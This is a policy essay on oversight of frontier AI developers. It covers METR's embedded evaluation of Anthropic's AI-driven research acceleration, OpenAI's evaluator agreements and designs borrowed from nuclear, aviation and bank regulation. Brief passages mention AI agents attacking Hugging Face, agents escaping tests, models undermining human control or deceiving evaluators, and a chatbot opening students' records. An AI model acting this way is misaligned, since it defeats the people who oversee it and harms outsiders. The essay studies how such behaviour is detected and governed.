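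On the same day, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six people received company computers and a place to work. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that their access to internal tools is roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. This arrangement specifies which employees' access the evaluators should match. The nuclear access rule would leave that open at an AI company, where some employees can see far more than others. Charnock and colleagues recommend the same standard, and add that a company should have to give a specific reason whenever it refuses a request.

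*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive material, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). METR's November report on Anthropic's research showed how much a company can withhold without a veto.

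### What METR concluded about Anthropic's research

If AI models help to build their successors, each generation could arrive sooner than the last and leave less time for testing. METR set out to measure how much this was happening at Anthropic. Its staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, starting before Amodei's pledge. They interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

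The results appeared on November 5 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

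The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do):

| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

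METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. The lowest alternative estimate, 1.1, would mean hardly any acceleration. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on many of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

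METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the old pace counts as 1 and the new one as 2, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers at the company described "signs of life".

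*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that adding recent models that Anthropic was using internally raised the estimate of the acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier calculation. Someone with access only to public models might reasonably have concluded that the pace had changed little.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August, the company said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its best estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from figures in the private report that one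 leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public version made the company seem more certain than it was. Boeing's description of MCAS was also technically accurate and left out what an overseer most needed to know. Unlike Boeing, Anthropic gave its outside reviewers the fuller version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR later wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

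### The missing evidence

Anthropic could redact any information in METR's report that was not already public. It kept METR's main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company wanted to keep rival developers from using its confidential information to speed up their own work. This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, which would defeat the purpose of a call to slow down.

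METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Some of this was hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than METR would have liked.

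The redactions matter more because the hidden evidence is ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. A second team might have read the same documents and arrived at 1.4. The AI blogger Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but wanted Congress to see the whole text. A cleared reader outside both organisations could at least judge whether METR's conclusion followed from the evidence, as GAO did when it examined the files at Naval Reactors.

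Anthropic also dropped one of METR's planned checks, on how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. A bank that did this to an OCC examiner would be breaking the law, but METR could only tell its readers that the check had not happened.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for what it called a first phase of embedded assessments. The company said each would get what its evaluation needed, including some resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and saved versions of models. The assessments are meant to complement OpenAI's "safety cases", its written arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use.

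Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has published the most detailed terms for such a trial. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work within OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is two person-years, as much labour as two resident inspectors put into a nuclear plant in a year. Apollo will look for attempts by models to undermine human control during tests or internal use, and for signs that training rewards this behaviour. It will also judge whether a model's written reasoning would reveal such an attempt.

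Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. On paper, these terms protect Apollo better than if OpenAI had a general right to remove anything non-public, though Apollo and OpenAI could still disagree about what counts as confidential.

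The rule on conversations with staff is more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish information from a discussion with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain what it could not conclude.

If an engineer told Apollo that the team had skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, Apollo would have to find a record showing this or ask OpenAI to confirm it, and asking might reveal who had talked. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, and a careful evaluator would look for corroboration even without it. But resident inspectors have private offices so that workers can bring them complaints, and the NRC can investigate without the plant owner's agreement. At Boeing, some of the most important warnings were in conversations and emails between colleagues.

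OpenAI also plans to have METR carry out two assessments. In the first, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. METR can choose what to investigate, but only within that run. The second assessment would be another test of OpenAI's monitoring, but the two organisations had only a preliminary agreement to carry it out.

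Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models, will instead help to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that this looked more like contract work than oversight. The work may well make OpenAI safer, but a consultant who helps with a training run would be badly placed to judge that run later. The fourth organisation, Transluce, is a research laboratory that develops ways to examine AI systems.

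Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators and its decision to invite them voluntarily, but objected that deciding access project by project does not fulfil Altman's promise of employee-like access. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the September 12 pledge. Mowshowitz thought this might be a retreat, and reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

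Narrow access is a poor way to find problems that nobody has thought to ask about, and finding them was a large part of the case for embedding evaluators. OpenAI can reply that this is only a first phase, and Apollo itself calls the work a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. Narrow access also has a practical justification, since six people with a defined question may accomplish more in four months than six people with access to the whole company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published seven weeks before the deal, warned that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored what they found.

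### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive losing a company's goodwill. It does accept free tokens, the units AI companies use to bill for their models, and Anthropic supplied them for the November report. This is a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, but a large investigation that relies on AI to read its evidence can use a lot of tokens.

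Job offers from AI companies could also influence evaluators. One person who worked on the November report had been discussing a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. An NRC inspector in such talks would have had to withdraw from the work entirely. METR might find such a rule hard to follow, because few people have the necessary skills and AI companies want to hire most of them.

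In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic says that evaluators should neither hold shares in the company they assess nor depend on it. Besides METR, it has chosen SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was also in early discussions with Hugging Face.

Accenture is the hardest of these to reconcile with Anthropic's own standard. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that the two companies were setting up a joint business group to sell and install its Claude models, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture has many other clients and may not need this income to survive, but a damaging report about Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales, and the people writing the report would know that. Accenture can supply far more staff than METR, so it might be useful for checking whether Anthropic follows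 written procedures, which a second auditor could easily check again. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

An evaluator may be too close to a company even if it takes no money from it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, and that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

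These ties create a real risk of cultural capture, but METR's conduct in November is evidence that it has not happened yet. METR questioned a claim in Anthropic's public risk report, told readers how much the company had redacted, and disclosed the cancelled check. It did so while acknowledging that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions.

### Oversight by invitation

Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but an OCC examiner's demands have the force of law. METR can only ask for documents and recommend changes, and Anthropic decides whether to provide the documents or make the changes.

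The evaluators can publish findings, an advantage over bank examiners, who must keep their ratings secret. Within a week of leaving Anthropic, METR told the public that AI had probably helped to double the pace of the company's research. Publicity is the evaluators' main source of influence, so every limit on what they can publish weakens them more than it would a regulator with legal powers.

The evaluators are also in a better position than Boeing's unit members because the developer does not control their salaries or promotion. They do not approve anything on the government's behalf, so a manager who is behind schedule on a model cannot press them for a signature. The company can still influence them through access, by narrowing the next assignment or choosing a more agreeable organisation, and the evaluators know this while they are writing.

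Developers have their own reasons to be careful about whom they let in. Evaluators who move between competitors could carry secrets with them, even by accident, and their employers are targets for hackers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public AI models in one, but METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising their activity, limiting what they can take off the premises, and making them wait before they join a competitor.

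Anthropic and OpenAI have made their promises in public, so expelling an evaluator after a critical report would be embarrassing. Neither had expelled an evaluator for this reason by the end of November. But a company can let an arrangement expire or offer less access the next time, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was avoiding scrutiny or had finished a project. Nuclear plant owners can't do either with the NRC's resident inspectors.

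## Arguments over which design to copy for AI

Anthropic and OpenAI can still decide whether an outside evaluator comes back. Many people proposing rules for AI want that decided by law instead. They disagree about whom to send into the companies and what those people should have the power to stop.

### Government supervisors with wide discretion

Wills wants governments to supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Developers would then report regularly on their work, safety measures and test results. If something in a report worried the supervisors, they could ask for more data, sit in on internal meetings and interview staff at any level.

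At first, officials might only give informal advice and pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. Wills would give officials this discretion because detailed rules for such a fast-changing technology would soon be out of date. The government could build expertise now and hold back stricter measures until it had evidence that it needed them.

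*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* treats supervision as a last resort, justified only if the goal outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion and supervision can achieve it. The paper concludes that frontier AI justifies supervision. The most doubtful part is whether supervision would work, given how slowly supervisors acted at Silicon Valley Bank.

Most of what a supervisor would want from an AI company, such as test results, AI agent logs and internal messages, is on computers, as it is at a bank. Working on site may therefore matter less than assigning the same supervisors to one company all year and giving them the power to demand any document. Being on site would still let supervisors examine a model directly, which is safer than sending them a copy, and let employees raise concerns in person.

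### Evaluators who stay

Charnock and colleagues want developers to start hosting independent evaluators now, without waiting for a law. The evaluators would continuously examine at least three things: how the company monitors its own AI agents, what security limits it puts on them, and whether its models behave deceptively or otherwise harmfully at any stage of their development. Evaluators who stay can check whether a repair still works after the company changes its systems. Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic visits only as an interim step.

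A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and the company would publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted. Evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charnock and colleagues want the worst cases to reach a government body as the practice matures, but until then complaints would go no further than the company's own governance bodies.

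Evaluators who work from a list of subjects can miss decisions that the list doesn't cover. At Boeing, nobody had to examine how all the changes to the 737 MAX worked together. A broader design would have a small permanent team oversee the whole company. Whether or not a model was due for release, the team would read internal messages, question executives and follow decisions such as how to set up a training run.

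The government could require companies to admit such a team but let private organisations supply it. Some of these organisations already know the companies and their staff. Several parts of the US government are competing to run AI policy, and expertise in a private organisation would remain useful whichever won. This design would also avoid placing government officials permanently inside private businesses.

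The evaluators would have no power to order changes, however, so the government would have to decide separately how to respond to each warning. The White House could set up the system quickly by pressing companies to cooperate, but a system based on informal pressure could end just as quickly. The evaluators' familiarity with the companies would also make capture more likely.

Some senior people at AI companies support closer scrutiny. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask governments to consider requiring standard reports on how far AI has taken over AI research. The 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Companies would, for example, report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, and disclose incidents involving internal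 systems. The paper also suggests that governments could require evaluations by accredited private auditors or public bodies. Pachocki and Clark's support does not commit their employers to these measures.

### From testing models to watching companies

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal regulation. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that they differed mainly over whether the government could block a release. OpenAI wanted a mandatory evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small unit of the Commerce Department. The center could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. Anthropic's plan, which Khan compares to the FAA's system, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

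Anthropic's plan copies the FAA's power to refuse approval. As Khan describes it, the plan would not let a developer's own employees make findings for the government, which members of Boeing's unit are allowed to do.

By September, Anthropic's chief executive was putting more weight on what happens before release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both problems can arise before a product launches. Amodei therefore called on governments to require Anthropic's competitors to admit embedded evaluators too.

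*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, turned this into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. The outline therefore keeps outside testing alongside embedded evaluators. The proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

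### Auditors whom the company hires

A rival approach relies on outside audits, like those of company accounts. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and hire a third party to audit their compliance with the law every year. OpenAI's plan included a similar annual audit in a federal law that would override state laws. Khan warns that if Congress overrides the state laws before the federal system is ready, neither will work for a time. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, in the same week as OpenAI's plan.

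A government that relies on private auditors needs some way to exclude bad ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants who audit listed American companies. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

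This resembles FAA delegation, because private people do checks that the government would otherwise have to do itself or go without. The main differences are these:

| | FAA unit member | Private AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Usually the manufacturer | An outside firm |
| Who chooses them | The manufacturer nominates; the FAA approves | The developer, perhaps from a list of accredited firms |
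| Timing | Throughout design and production | Once a year under SB 315 |
| Effect of their decision | Can stand as the FAA's own finding | A report on compliance, which does not approve a model |

An outside auditor has a career beyond the developer, whose managers cannot block the auditor's promotion. But the United States has only about five frontier developers, so an auditing firm with two of them as clients would lose half its business from them if one left. Gujarat's pollution auditors were also outsiders, and under the old system they often reported what the plants wanted. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

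Khan points out that the audit in OpenAI's plan would check whether a developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework and careful records could pass even an honest audit.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out serious deception only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, because the top two are not yet feasible. Even a good auditor therefore could not currently promise to catch a company determined to mislead.

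They want private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on the government's expertise. Khan replies that because there are so few developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry starting from scratch.

### Protecting the leaders or letting them police themselves

Some critics fear that strict rules would protect today's leading companies. Khan compares audits and mandatory evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes able to compete at the frontier. The harm depends on where the law sets the threshold and who pays, and OpenAI's plan did not settle either question.

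Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company's interest in a rule does not make the rule wrong, but it is a good reason not to let the company set the threshold. Congress could also reduce the burden on newcomers by charging fees in proportion to the computing power a developer uses. It would be harder to keep a licence requirement for training large models from hurting start-ups, because any delay in granting a licence helps the companies that already have one.

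Karpf's larger concern is that the industry will end up regulating itself. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, does little to prevent this. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties.

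In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026), an AI auditor, gives a small example of what self-policing can miss. August found that a university chatbot meant to answer general questions had been opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault but did not officially record it, because no rule required them to. Naval Reactors records such near misses, but most organisations August audits do not.

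August wants laws that require developers to register frontier models before release, report incidents by a fixed deadline and admit independent auditors to their testing environments. These laws would not force anyone to slow down, so they might attract support from people who oppose Amodei's plan. They would also give an embedded overseer clear legal requirements to enforce.

### How many people it would take

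The NRC has at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. The same staffing at each of five AI companies would require at least 10 people. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size at five AI companies would total 75 to 100 people.

The Commerce Department's center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The last column divides that budget among the overseers, as if CAISSI did nothing else:

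| Model for the team | People per company | People at five companies | CAISSI's budget per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC residents | 2 | 10 | $1 million |
| METR's team at Anthropic, October 2026 | 6 | 30 | About $333,000 |
| Federal Reserve teams, 2014 | 15 to 20 | 75 to 100 | $100,000 to $133,000 |
| OCC team at JPMorgan, 2012 | About 65 | About 325 | About $31,000 |

CAISI could afford the first team and perhaps the second, but only by giving up its other work. The money would have to cover computing, security and travel as well as salaries, so the Federal Reserve's model would leave too little to hire people whom AI companies also want. CAISI's British counterpart has about eight times the budget, roughly $80 million, which would provide at least $800,000 for each member of a team of 75 to 100.

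Ten residents would also need more help than the table shows. NRC residents can call on regional specialists, risk analysts and lawyers, who don't always answer promptly. Without such support, two people at an AI company could attend meetings and hear complaints, but they could not repeat many of its tests.

Wills suggests that governments can attract some experts, despite lower pay, by offering them the chance to make decisions in the public interest. This offer would work better for recruiting supervisors who could delay a dangerous model than for recruiting ones who could only report on it.

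CAISSI also lacks stability. It hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and in November the center still had no permanent leader. It also stopped publishing its research on AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites an October report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. On November 8, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News cited two former officials who said a White House office had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, and the White House did not answer the Associated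 Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Supporters of the arrangement think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, but a center whose influence depends on the president's favor would be in a weak position to issue an unwelcome report. The director of Naval Reactors has much stronger protection against dismissal. An overseer inside an AI company could be entirely independent of it and still have nobody willing to act on a warning.

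### How well each design fits frontier AI

Every older design suits some features of frontier AI and fits others badly:

| Design | Good fit | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|
| NRC residents | Few companies to cover; residents can see problems before release | The NRC grades findings partly by a measure of risk that AI lacks |
| FAA delegation | Experts and secrets stay inside the company | New and uncertain work, which a company's employees would judge |
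| Bank supervision | Supervisors can judge new practices without a detailed rule | Needs many scarce experts, who may act late |
| Naval Reactors | Deep expertise, and control from design onwards | Depends on the government owning the technology and limiting changes |
| Private embedded evaluators | Existing expertise, and access during training | The company can end the access unless a law protects it |
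| Auditors hired by the company | Private firms can add staff without waiting for a public budget | Few clients, annual visits and no agreed standard |

The small number of companies makes permanent teams affordable but also makes each company more important to the government. Closing one of about 100 reactors would be expensive, but stopping one of five frontier developers could remove a fifth of the industry, so supervisors might hesitate to do it. They could at least look for weaknesses the companies share by having one specialist team examine the same question at all five.

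Fast AI progress is a greater problem for some oversight designs than for others. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems completed 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. If AI took over all of it, they argue, the pace of progress would depend on r, the returns to research effort, which compares how fast AI adds research labour with how fast new discoveries become harder to make. Progress would gradually fade if r were below 1, continue at the same rate if r were exactly 1, and accelerate if r were above 1.

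Estimates from past AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. An annual audit would then have to cover as much change as now happens in ten years, and a quarterly report would have to cover two and a half years' worth. About seven years' worth of change would happen in the 255 days the NRC aims to take to grade a serious finding.

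These figures could be far too high. Chan and colleagues warn that the data are limited and that a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent such an acceleration. But a developer can outpace an annual audit without becoming ten times faster, since agents can escape a test in a week.

Officials with discretion can respond faster than officials who must rewrite a rule. Khan sees a drawback in this flexibility, because an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever understands the technology best, which will usually be the developer. American law normally requires agencies to publish binding rules in draft, invite comments and explain their decisions. That process is slow, but it lets outsiders see what a company asked for. When a supervisor gives informal advice in a meeting, outsiders have much less to examine.

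The need to protect trade secrets favours employees with delegated authority, because they already know the secrets, but the company pays their salaries. Outsiders can reduce the risk of leaks by working on company premises. Charnock and colleagues argue that this allows stronger security than remote access, although an evaluator on site may come across secrets unrelated to the assessment. Wills warns that hackers would also target the supervisors. Khan suggests that companies file confidential, unredacted copies of public reports with a regulator, who could check whether the redactions were justified. Under such a rule, a government official could have read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November report.

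An FAA-style test of a finished model would come too late for dangers that arise during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Residents, bank-style supervisors and embedded evaluators could monitor development if they had access. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify what to report.

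The lack of an agreed measure of risk affects every design. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, or the danger that people will lose control of it. Under OpenAI's plan, the government's center would develop the methods with the companies it would measure. If an AI regulator published a table like the NRC's colour thresholds today, it would have to invent the numbers.

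An AI law could rely less on such numbers by penalizing failures that are easier to establish, such as a developer skipping a test, not reporting an incident or not finishing a repair on time. Even these failures need careful definitions. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and Khan points out that four years later the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report.
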